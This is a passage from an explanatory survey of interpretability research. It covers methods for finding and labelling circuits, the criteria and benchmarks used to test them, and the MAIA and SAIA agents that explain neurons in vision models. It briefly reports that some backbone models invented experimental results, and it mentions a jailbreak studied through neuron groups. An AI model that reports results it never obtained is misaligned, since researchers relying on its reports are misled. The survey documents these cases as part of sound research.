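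In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated both grouping and labelling, using MLP neurons instead of learned features. They cite *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which found that circuits of MLP neurons can be about as sparse as circuits of SAE features. Marks and colleagues had found a large gap in sparsity, perhaps partly because their "neurons" included single coordinates of the residual stream and attention outputs. Using neurons requires no extra network and leaves no reconstruction error, but a sparse circuit can still contain polysemantic neurons.

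ADAG groups neurons that respond to the same input tokens and promote the same outputs. One language model then proposes several labels for each group, another predicts the group's scores from each label, and ADAG keeps the label that gives the most accurate predictions. On the state-capitals task in Llama 3.1 8B, predictions from automatic labels were about as accurate as those from human labels for input effects (average correlations of 0.774 for automatic labels and 0.779 for human ones) and more accurate for output effects (0.812 and 0.648). This comparison favors the automatic labels because ADAG selects them by the same measure. ADAG also found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak that elicits harmful medical advice.

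A simpler pipeline gives a language model only written descriptions of the features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini sort such descriptions into supernodes, which cost about 5 cents per small graph and 60 cents per large one. They built the graphs for Gemma-2-2B with an open-source library that Anthropic released in May 2025.

They compared the results with human groupings of 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a supernode's label and had to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to that supernode. It succeeded 80.8% of the time for the pipeline's groups and 66.6% for the human ones. This test favours the pipeline, which used the same kind of descriptions to form its groups. When the model had to pick out text that activates the group, the scores were almost equal, at 81.7% for the pipeline's groups and 81.8% for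 the human ones.

For 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, the pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate state or country. Doubling the activity of these supernodes raised the probability of the right answer, and setting their activity to zero lowered that probability.

Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia sentences and had GPT-5.4 pick ten for human review. They found two of the ten interesting. In one, features about rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". They suggest that the model was planning to name a river. But "North Fork" is a common river name, so the features could also reflect a simple association.

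The pipeline did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. It ignores each feature's layer, token position and edges to other features, all of which people use when they read a graph.

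## Testing whether a discovered circuit is right

Labels for a circuit's components are useful only if the circuit contains the right components. Wang and colleagues set three criteria for their hand-made IOI circuit, which later studies use in some form. A circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour (faithfulness), include everything the model uses for that behaviour (completeness) and leave out everything else (minimality).

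### Three criteria

Let F(S) be the average logit difference when the components in S run normally and the rest are ablated. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and C − K is the circuit without a set of components K.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(C) − F(M)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C − K) − F(M − K)| is small for every set K of components in C.
- **Minimality:** for every component *v* in C, there is some set K of the circuit's other components for which |F(C − K − *v*) − F(C − K)| is large.

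Testing for completeness can reveal backup components that a circuit leaves out. Suppose heads P and Q can each supply the right name, but the circuit includes only Q. Removing Q lowers the circuit's logit difference from 3.5 to 0. Removing Q from the full model lowers the logit difference only to 3.3, because P still supplies the name. The gap of 3.3 between the two results shows that the circuit is missing something.

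In the minimality test, a backup head can stay in the circuit because removing it matters once the main heads, as the set K, are gone. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers search for bad cases instead of testing every K.

Most recent studies normalise faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use this formula, where ∅ is the model with everything ablated:

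*f* = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

If the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, −3.5 with everything ablated and 2.1 for the circuit, then *f* = (2.1 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.8. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which would give 2.1 / 3.5 = 0.6. Khadka uses KL divergence, with *f* = 1 − KL / KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence with every edge cut. All three measures are called faithfulness, so scores from different studies are often not comparable.

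### High scores for the wrong reason

A circuit can reach *f* = 1 because two mistakes cancel. If it omits one head that adds 1.0 to the logit difference and another that subtracts 1.0, the total is unchanged. Averaging over prompts can also hide errors. A circuit that scores 0.2 on half the prompts and 1.8 on the other half averages 1. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's scores vary widely across prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

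Search algorithms also optimise the score directly, so they may find circuits that exploit it. Khadka compares this to reward hacking, which is why the MechRL study tested whether each circuit was necessary, by removing it, and specific, by replacing it with a random circuit of equal size. It also checked whether the circuits contained the components that people had found by hand, and they included all seven known components for gendered pronouns and 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement.

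A necessity test is easy to pass, because removing any set of edges that contains one essential edge breaks the behaviour. Random circuits of equal size are also a weak baseline. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) made the comparison harder by using larger random circuits. The hand-made IOI and Greater-Than circuits were still more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges.

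Shi and colleagues' tests of necessity gave less reassuring results. On IOI and Greater-Than, replacing the circuit's activations with ones from corrupted prompts did more damage than replacing the whole model's. This did not happen with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it, especially when the replacement values come from corrupted prompts.

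### Models with known circuits

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, produces transformers whose correct circuits are known because it translates a program directly into weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP layers can do.

One such program outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". For "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled model, the first MLP layer marks each "x", and a head in the second layer averages the marks. The model's other head and other MLP layer do nothing, so a circuit that includes them is wrong. But the correct circuit still depends on the ablation method, as Miller and colleagues showed with this program.

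Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so a method that succeeds on Tracr models may fail on real models. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, trains its models with gradient descent instead. Training repeatedly swaps a component's activation for its value on another input, and adjusts the weights so that the output changes as the program's would if the matching variable were swapped. It also adjusts them so that swaps outside the intended circuit don't affect the output. The resulting weights are more realistic, but people still choose the mechanism, and ordinary training might never produce it.

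Mueller and colleagues trained a model in this style for IOI and measured how well several methods ranked its edges. The best was a version of EAP-IG that blends activations instead of input embeddings, with an AUC of 0.81. Plain EAP reached 0.73 and random scores 0.44. Exact activation patching of every edge, which EAP approximates, came last at 0.28. They suggest that they gave it too few examples because it is slow, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together. Too few examples is probably not a sufficient explanation, because noise should pull a score towards the random one, not below it.

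### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

That known-circuit model is one part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). The correct circuits are unknown in the rest of its circuit track, where the benchmark compares methods by faithfulness. It has four tasks: IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each tested only on tasks it can do. The benchmark fixes the corrupted prompts in advance and takes final scores from a private test set.

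Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. MIB plots *f* against the share of edges kept and computes two scores:

- **CPR** (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so it rewards circuits that boost the right answer.
- **CMD** (integrated circuit–model distance) is the area between the curve and the line *f* = 1. Lower is better, so it rewards circuits that match the model, including parts that work against the right answer.

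For example, suppose *f* is 0 with no edges, 0.6 with 10% of them, 1.2 with 50% and 1 with all of them. Joining these points with straight lines and taking the area underneath gives a CPR of 0.03 + 0.36 + 0.55 = 0.94. Doing the same with the distances from 1 (1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0) gives a CMD of 0.07 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.24.

Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. In GPT-2 small, the circuits that people might hope to read have up to about 325 edges and cover only 1% of the horizontal axis. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include more than half the edges gets a CMD of about 0.75, and random circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75.

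In the original comparison, EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average. Methods that keep or drop whole components did poorly, because keeping a component also keeps all its outgoing edges.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team combined existing methods, and its "hybrid" entry averaged scores from three versions of EAP and from Edge Pruning. Another noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on some samples of the data and negative on others. It resampled the training data many times, dropped edges whose scores had inconsistent signs, and controlled the share of positive edges in the circuit. The third team scored whole paths from input to output.

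The table shows CMD and then CPR for the three settings in which both leading teams' entries and the main baselines have results.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
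| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Consistent-sign edges | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

The hybrid ensemble has the highest CPR in all three settings, but the better methods have nearly the same CMD. A CPR of 2.43 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. Such circuits would have a CMD of at least 1.43, so the two numbers in that cell must come from different selections of edges.

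Arad and colleagues found no clear winner. The entries had many missing results, and nobody compared running times. The consistent-sign method did badly on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.09 for plain EAP. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* later tested RelP on Llama-3.1. RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second-best on the other two, but the paper compared it only with the original baselines, not the competition entries.

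### How much circuits and scores vary

MIB fixes the ablation method and the prompts. Outside a benchmark, researchers choose these themselves, and Miller and colleagues found that seven well-known circuit studies used seven different combinations of settings. Some seemingly trivial choices changed the IOI circuit's score. When John is the giver, the score was higher for sentences that begin "John and Mary" than for those that begin "Mary and John". It also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean for mean ablation.

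The order of averaging also matters. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5 and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Averaging the logit differences first gives 3 / 3 = 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 200% and 80%, which average to 140%.

Changing the data can also change which circuit a search finds. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using the IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement tasks. They first measured exact patching effects in GPT-2 small and found that an edge's effect varied across prompts by about half its average size. EAP's estimates varied by more than their average size.

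They then drew 100 bootstrap samples, which are datasets made by picking prompts from the original at random with replacement, and searched for a circuit using each. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56, compared with 0.79 for new datasets from the same generator and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Changing the search settings affected the circuits even more. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, the circuit found by one version of EAP-IG had an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit.

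Some of this instability may reflect poor circuits. In the comparison of settings, the IOI circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model's answer on at least 69% of prompts. A single different edge also lowers overlap considerably when circuits are this small. For example, two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge share 6 of their 8 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.75. Greater-Than is better evidence of instability, because its circuits still varied even though most disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts.

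Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and they tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also recommend testing several settings and several strengths of corruption.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three sources of variation and reaches a different conclusion about each. The first is resampling, and a new method called CEAP reduces the variation it causes. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient, while CEAP multiplies the change during each step by the gradient at that step and adds the results. Suppose an activation rises by 3 in the first step, where the gradient is 1, and by 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG estimates an effect of 4 × 0.5 = 2, while CEAP gives the correct value, 3 × 1 +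 1 × 0 = 3.

Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is the sum of several branches, CEAP's underlying score always ranks a branch higher if patching it has a larger effect. The score behind EAP-IG doesn't guarantee this. In four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples about as much as EAP-IG's or more, with similar faithfulness.

Wu and colleagues consider the second source, rephrasing, a much deeper problem. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, patching a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs made the model favour singular ones on a prompt from elsewhere in the data. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete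 circuit for a task, because a task can be phrased in countless ways.

This does not necessarily contradict the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, because they did not paraphrase the agreement task and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. Two datasets with a similar mix of templates can have similar averages even if each template uses its own circuit.

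In weight-sparse models, circuit overlap between templates rose with sparsity, but overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a comparable amount. The models may therefore be reusing the same few neurons for everything, rather than one compact circuit for all of a task's templates.

The third source is variation in faithfulness between prompts, which Wu and colleagues think is mostly harmless. On one prompt, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit and about 80 with a larger one. Such extremes usually occur when the full model's output barely changes between the corrupted and clean prompts, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. If the model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, *f* is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. This probably explains the most extreme scores that Miller and colleagues saw, which reached tens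 of thousands of per cent. The average is still not a good guide to faithfulness on single prompts.

### Statistical tests and proofs

Shi and colleagues turned the criteria for a circuit into three hypothesis tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the model should each have about an even chance of outscoring the other.
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the model's remaining performance should be statistically unrelated to its original performance.
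- **Minimality:** every edge should matter more than an irrelevant one. To estimate how much irrelevant edges matter, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed single edges from them. A real edge had to have a larger effect than 90% of these.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
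| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small fail every test. Removing about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit, or a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, causes little loss of faithfulness. The Greater-Than result is consistent with that of ACDC, which kept only a quarter of the edges in the hand-made Greater-Than circuit.

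The equivalence test is very strict because it counts how often the circuit or the model scores higher, not by how much. A circuit that always scored 0.01 below the model would fail. Passing the independence test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit passes when the test finds no relationship, and with too little data the test may miss one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

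Instead of relying on statistical evidence, Hadad and colleagues can prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's over a range of inputs, and also over a range of ablation values. Their program joins a copy of the circuit to the full network, feeds the network's possible activations into the ablated parts of the copy, and uses a verification tool to bound the difference in output. On four image classifiers, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this test. Building the proof into the search produced circuits of similar size that all passed, but each took between 3 and 90 minutes to find instead of under a second.

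Combining the two proofs also guarantees that adding components never breaks a working circuit, provided that the range of ablation values covers the range of inputs and any mixture of allowed values is also allowed. A single greedy pass then leaves no component or group of components that could still be removed without breaking the circuit.

Hadad and colleagues can also calculate a lower limit on circuit size. They look for small "blocking sets", groups of components from which every working circuit must include at least one. If the blocking sets are {a, b}, {b, c} and {d}, the smallest set with a member from each is {b, d}, so every working circuit has at least two components. A working circuit whose size equals the lower limit is provably the smallest possible.

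*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that the final circuit will stay the same if the dataset is changed by no more than a set number of edits. It repeats the search on copies of the dataset with examples randomly removed, and abstains on components for which the results are too inconsistent. This addresses the resampling problem directly, but a stable circuit can still explain the behaviour poorly.

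### Several circuits can pass the same test

A circuit that passes these tests may not be the only one that does. Hadad and colleagues give the example of an XOR network whose output is always x₂. Of the 64 subsets of its six components, 16 compute x₂ exactly on every input. Five of those have no unnecessary components. One is the component v₁, which reads x₂ directly. The other four each combine x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₂ so that x₁ cancels. These are different explanations of the same output, and more data can't distinguish between them.

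The completeness test doesn't help here either. Removing a component from an XOR sum changes the full network and the circuit in exactly the same way, so all 16 subsets pass. The problem also arises in a language model, GPT-2 small, where DiscoGP found two nearly disjoint IOI circuits.

One reply is that such results depend on lenient tests. Requiring a circuit to match the model's full output, as Edge Pruning normally does, reduces the number of circuits that pass, but even then two IOI circuits overlapped by only 0.34.

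Another reply is that a model may really have several mechanisms for one behaviour, such as the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. In that case, the best answer is a larger circuit that includes them all. This reply holds when ablations in the full model show that each alternative takes over from the others. It doesn't resolve cases where a subset of components can do the task alone but the intact model may not use it that way.

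Circuits can also differ because they were found for different tasks. Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task. If so, a circuit found with zero ablation and a different one found with mean ablation could both be correct.

Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable results do not prove that several circuits are equally correct, since noise in the estimates could produce the same pattern. Their overlap measure also counts every edge equally, so it could hide a stable core of edges when the rest vary. They suggest reporting a distribution over circuits instead of a single one, starting with how often each edge appears across bootstrap samples. However, these frequencies would miss any alternative circuit that the search method never selects. For example, in the XOR network, a greedy search that tests the components in a fixed order returns the same circuit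 every time.

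## How MAIA experiments on vision models and reports its findings

Even a faithful, stable circuit doesn't explain what its components do. Researchers have tried to automate that explanation too, starting with single neurons in vision models. A group at MIT introduced MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent) in 2024. It designs its own experiments on a neuron and then describes what activates it. MAIA builds on two earlier projects by the same group, one that generated captions for neurons and one in which a language model chose its own tests.

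### Captions first, then experiments

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, described each neuron in a single pass. Their method, MILAN, collects the 15 images that activate a neuron most and marks the regions responsible. A captioning model trained on human descriptions of such regions proposes candidates, and MILAN picks the description *d* with the highest value of

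log P(*d* | regions) − 0.2 × log P(*d*)

The first term is higher for descriptions that people would likely give these regions. The second penalises descriptions that people use for many neurons. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "grass near animals" has 0.08 and 0.0005. With natural logarithms the scores are −1.70 and −1.01, so MILAN picks the more specific description.

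MILAN cannot test its answer on new images. It mislabelled brass instruments as noodle dishes, and its description of a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes omitted the cupcakes.

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 small functions that imitate parts of a network. A language model has to work out what each function does by testing it on inputs of its choice. One function scores words by their association with road transport. GPT-4 first tried unrelated words and got 0.98 for "car" and almost 0 for "cat", "tree" and the others. It then tried more vehicles. "Bus" scored 0.98 and "motorcycle" 0.95, but "boat" and "helicopter" were close to 0. GPT-4 concluded that the function responds to ground transportation. This is slightly too broad, since "train" had scored only 0.13.

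The GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, partly because it searched too narrowly. It tended to start with simple words such as "apple", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to, say, The New York Times. On functions that respond to a concept, it succeeded 56% of the time without examples and 89% of the time when it started from ten examples, two of them relevant. GPT-4 also reached 89% from the examples alone, so running experiments did not improve its success rate there. Experiments did help on functions that look up facts, such as a country's capital, raising the success rate from 74% with examples alone to 92%.

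### One neuron, from query to revised hypothesis

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches. The agent, MAIA, runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. Its instructions describe two Python classes. The `System` class wraps the neuron under study. It takes a list of images and returns the neuron's highest activation on each, along with a copy of the image that highlights the region responsible. The `Tools` class contains functions that find, generate, edit and describe images, and functions that keep a log.

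MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, an account from the group's own laboratory, follows MAIA through one neuron:

1. **Query.** A user asks which visual concepts the neuron detects.
2. **Real images.** MAIA retrieves the images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, that activate the neuron most. They show people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks.
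3. **Hypotheses.** MAIA lists three explanations: facial expressions, chins or neckties.
4. **Experiments.** It generates and edits images to test each explanation separately. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increases the neuron's activation.
5. **Revision.** MAIA updates its list and either runs another experiment or gives its answer.

For each experiment MAIA writes a short program. A program for the bow-tie test could look like this, with an invented prompt:

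```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    prompts = ["a man in a white shirt, facing the camera"]
    edits = ["replace the open collar with a bow tie"]
    pictures, titles = tools.edit_images(prompts, edits)
    scores, highlighted = system.neuron(pictures)
    notes = tools.describe_images(highlighted, titles)
    tools.log_experiment(scores, highlighted, titles, notes)
```

The editing tool generates a picture from the prompt and then changes it, so MAIA can compare the neuron's responses to the same man with and without the tie. If the neuron were responding to his chin or expression, the tie should make little difference. MAIA can also keep the concept and change its surroundings, for example by comparing a bow tie on a pet with one on a child.

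MAIA experiments by changing the model's inputs. It does not search for circuits, and it never ablates or patches a component. Its experiments can show what makes a neuron active, but not what later components do with its output or whether any behaviour depends on it. Later agents, which work on language models, patch components directly.

### What the user gets, and what is missing

A finding passes through several steps before it reaches the user, and each step drops some information.

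| Step | Passed on | Left out | How a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of ImageNet | The 15 images with the highest activations | All weaker responses | Try other images on the neuron |
| Test of one image | Highest activation and highlighted region | Weaker responses elsewhere in the image | Rerun the program |
| Experiment log | Results that MAIA chooses to save | Everything else | Compare the program with the log |
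| Description of images | Text about the highlighted regions | Details that the text omits | Look at the images |
| Final report | A description and a short label | Activations, rejected hypotheses, uncertainty | Read the whole log |

Later experiments can use only the results that MAIA has saved in its log. Its instructions require it to end every experiment with a log entry, but MAIA chooses what to include.

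The descriptions come from a separate instance of GPT-4V that has not seen the earlier experiments or the current hypotheses. Shaham and colleagues added this step to limit confirmation bias, because a model that has seen a hypothesis about neckties may describe any collar as a necktie. But MAIA controls when descriptions are generated, and it tends to request them when earlier hypotheses have failed or the images are complicated. A wrong hypothesis that seems to fit may therefore never be checked this way.

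At the end, MAIA gives the user a description of the neuron's behaviour and a label such as "wheels on cars". If the neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, the report should list them all. MAIA is instructed to answer only once it is confident, and the report has no separate place for doubts, so a label based on one lucky image can look the same as one supported by ten tests.

In one run, MAIA generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more than any of the real images had. It then gave the neuron a label specific to that scene, without testing anything more general. MAIA's instructions may encourage this mistake by having it revise its hypotheses only when activations are higher than before, although a surprisingly low activation can be just as informative. The project page for *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* has full experiment logs that readers can browse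 for similar gaps in testing.

### How well the labels predict activations

Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 neurons in each of three vision models: ResNet-152, an image classifier; DINO, a transformer trained without labels; and the image half of CLIP, which matches pictures with text. Eight interpretability researchers labelled a quarter of the neurons, using the same tools and instructions as MAIA. The researchers typically ran seven experiments per neuron, and as many as 39 on hard ones.

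The correct labels for these neurons are unknown, so the main test measures how well a label predicts activations on new images. For the label "intricate masks", GPT-4 writes seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron, such as a Venetian mask, and seven for neutral images, such as a red bus. It does the same for the labels from MILAN and the human expert, for a total of 42 prompts. A second instance of GPT-4 then picks the seven prompts that best fit each label and the seven that fit it least. An image generator, DALL-E 3, turns the selected prompts into images, and the researchers measure the neuron's activations on them.

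Pooling the prompts can expose an incomplete label. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but its label mentions only trains, a dog picture from another method's prompts may be among the neutral images and activate the neuron strongly. The test won't reveal the omission if every method misses the dogs.

The table gives the average activation on the positive images and then on the neutral ones. CLIP-Dissect, another one-pass method, matches a neuron's activations against a list of concepts.

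| Model | MAIA | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.50 / 1.33 | 2.99 / 1.42 | 3.37 / 1.14 | 4.15 / 1.34 |
| DINO | 1.93 / −0.22 | 1.03 / −0.32 | 0.46 / −0.20 | 2.75 / −0.55 |
| CLIP | 3.41 / 1.75 | 2.79 / 1.74 | 3.36 / 1.55 | 3.29 / 1.89 |

The averages in the DINO row are recalculated from the paper's layer-by-layer results because several of the published averages do not match those results. The published average for human experts on positive images was 1.97, nearly the same as MAIA's, but the recalculated average is well above MAIA's.

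MAIA clearly beat MILAN on all three models, but the comparison with CLIP-Dissect was much closer. On ResNet-152 and CLIP, CLIP-Dissect produced a slightly larger gap in activation between positive and neutral images. When Shaham and colleagues rescaled each neuron's activations to a common range, MAIA led narrowly, by 0.85 to 0.80 on ResNet-152 and 1.14 to 1.12 on CLIP. On these two models, MAIA's experiments added little to what a one-pass method could find.

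Labels were also much more informative in late layers. In the last part of ResNet-152, MAIA's positive images averaged 7.10 and its neutral images 1.74. Near the start of CLIP, the labels had almost no predictive value, with averages of 2.10 and 2.07.

Shaham and colleagues describe MAIA's labels as often on par with those of experts, but their test of how useful the labels are to people gave less favourable results. Participants read a label and had to pick, from four sets of images, the set that strongly activated the neuron. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

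| Model | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

The researchers also built 85 synthetic neurons whose correct labels they knew. Each one uses an object detector to respond to a concept such as "stripes", to either of two concepts, or to one concept only when another is present. Human judges preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the expert's 53% of the time. The detector handles only fairly simple concepts, so this test leaves out neurons such as those that detect edges or the spoke pattern that flowers and bicycle wheels share.

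*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader test than most human evaluations, in which raters judge whether a label fits the images that activate a neuron most. Those evaluations measure only recall, so "animal" would pass for a neuron that responds only to black dogs. The paper instead estimates the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across a whole dataset. On two vision models, the best method overall was Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. It outperformed recent methods based on language models, including MAIA. The test suits a weighted sum better than MAIA's labels, since MAIA is instructed to give only the concepts that activate a neuron most.

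### Tools and backbones

MAIA's labels were less accurate on average when it lacked either image generation or the search for real images. Replacing Stable Diffusion, its usual image generator, with DALL-E 3 raised the average activation on positive images from 3.56 to 4.64 for ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 for CLIP, but lowered it slightly for DINO. The test images also came from DALL-E 3, so some of the gain may come from using the same generator for the experiments and the test.

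The tools also make mistakes that MAIA may not detect. Stable Diffusion may add a flag when prompted for a flagpole without one, and the editing tool may remove the wrong object or nothing at all. MAIA's instructions therefore call for replacing objects instead of removing them.

Weaker backbone models made more basic mistakes. When Shaham and colleagues tried Gemini 1.0 Pro and the open model LLaVA-Next, both long since superseded, the models copied example programs from the instructions and sometimes invented results. Gemini once tested a picture of a dog on grass and then reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat.

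Running many experiments per neuron also takes a lot of computation. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes MAIA as impractical for the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder, but feasible once another method has narrowed them down to a handful.

### Dog breeds and their backgrounds

In a more practical test, Shaham and colleagues examined whether MAIA's findings could improve a model. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller classifier, to recognise four dog breeds in a dataset where each breed usually appears against one kind of background. The pairings change in the test images, so a classifier that relies on the background makes mistakes.

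The researchers first used a statistical method to pick the 50 most informative neurons in the final layer. For each one, MAIA generated images of dogs of different breeds in different places and decided whether the neuron responded to a single breed regardless of the background. MAIA kept 22 neurons, and the researchers then trained a simple classifier on their outputs, still using the biased data.

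| Neurons used | Number | Data for the final classifier | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (original model) | 512 | biased | 73.1% |
| Statistical selection | 50 | biased | 77.9% |
| Statistical selection | 22 | biased | 75.7% |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | biased | 70.5% |
| Chosen from MILAN's captions | 23 | biased | 78.6% |
| Chosen from GPT-4V's captions | 23 | biased | 69.0% |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | biased | 83.7% |
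| Statistical selection | 147 | balanced | 83.0% |
| Statistical selection | 22 | balanced | 86.5% |

The most informative comparison is with GPT-4V, which is also MAIA's backbone but here captioned the top images without running experiments. Its accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 83.7% for MAIA. This is better evidence for the value of experiments than the label tests, because a neuron that responds to corgis on a beach and one that responds to corgis anywhere can have the same top images, and telling them apart requires new images.

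The setting was favourable, however. The instructions listed the dataset's five environments and told MAIA to reject neurons that depend on anything other than the dog, although they did not say which breed went with which background. As with SHIFT, people already knew what kind of signal to remove. An earlier version of Stable Diffusion had also generated the whole dataset, so MAIA's generated images probably resembled those in the dataset unusually closely. The researchers discarded neurons and trained a new classifier but left the network's weights unchanged, whereas later agents try to edit the weights.

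MAIA can also look for biases in a classifier's output. The `System` class then returns the probability of a class in ResNet-152 instead of a neuron's activation, and MAIA looks for images of that class with low probabilities. MAIA found that the model was likely to misclassify black labradors, which suggests a bias towards yellow ones. It found no such weakness for flagpoles. The results are examples without a success rate, so they do not show how many biases MAIA misses. Shaham and colleagues caution that failing to find a problem is not evidence that none exists.

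### SAIA: testing the conclusion before reporting it

MAIA's direct successor, SAIA (Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent), has to test its conclusion before it stops, whereas MAIA stops when it is confident. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues built SAIA on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find which visual attributes a model relies on when it recognises an object (*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, 2025).

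In one run, SAIA concluded that a model recognised teddy bears best in educational settings. A separate instance of Claude then wrote prompts for teddy bears in such settings and elsewhere, and an image generator turned them into pictures. If the first group doesn't score clearly higher than the second, SAIA has to explain the mismatch and start a new round of experiments. Here it noticed that pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, and it revised its explanation. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, and the limit was ten.

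Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with known dependencies. Each model combines an object detector with a condition, such as a bird detector that lowers its score if there is no beach in the background. SAIA's explanations predicted the models' scores more accurately over successive rounds. They also outperformed those of a MAIA-style agent with the same backbone and tools, even when compared with the best of ten separate runs of that agent, so the advantage does not come only from making more attempts.

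The prediction test favours SAIA because it is very similar to the one SAIA uses to check itself. In a different comparison, GPT-4 judged which explanation was closer to the known answer. When the dependency was strong, it preferred SAIA's explanation to each alternative about 60% of the time, a modest advantage.

Dependencies on two attributes were harder to find. Li and colleagues built five models that needed both attributes, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and five for which either one was enough. SAIA found both attributes in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, while the MAIA-style agent never found both. They think SAIA stops too early in the second group. If it concludes that the model responds more strongly to wooden benches, its check compares wooden benches with other benches. Few of those other benches are likely to be on a beach, so the incomplete explanation passes.

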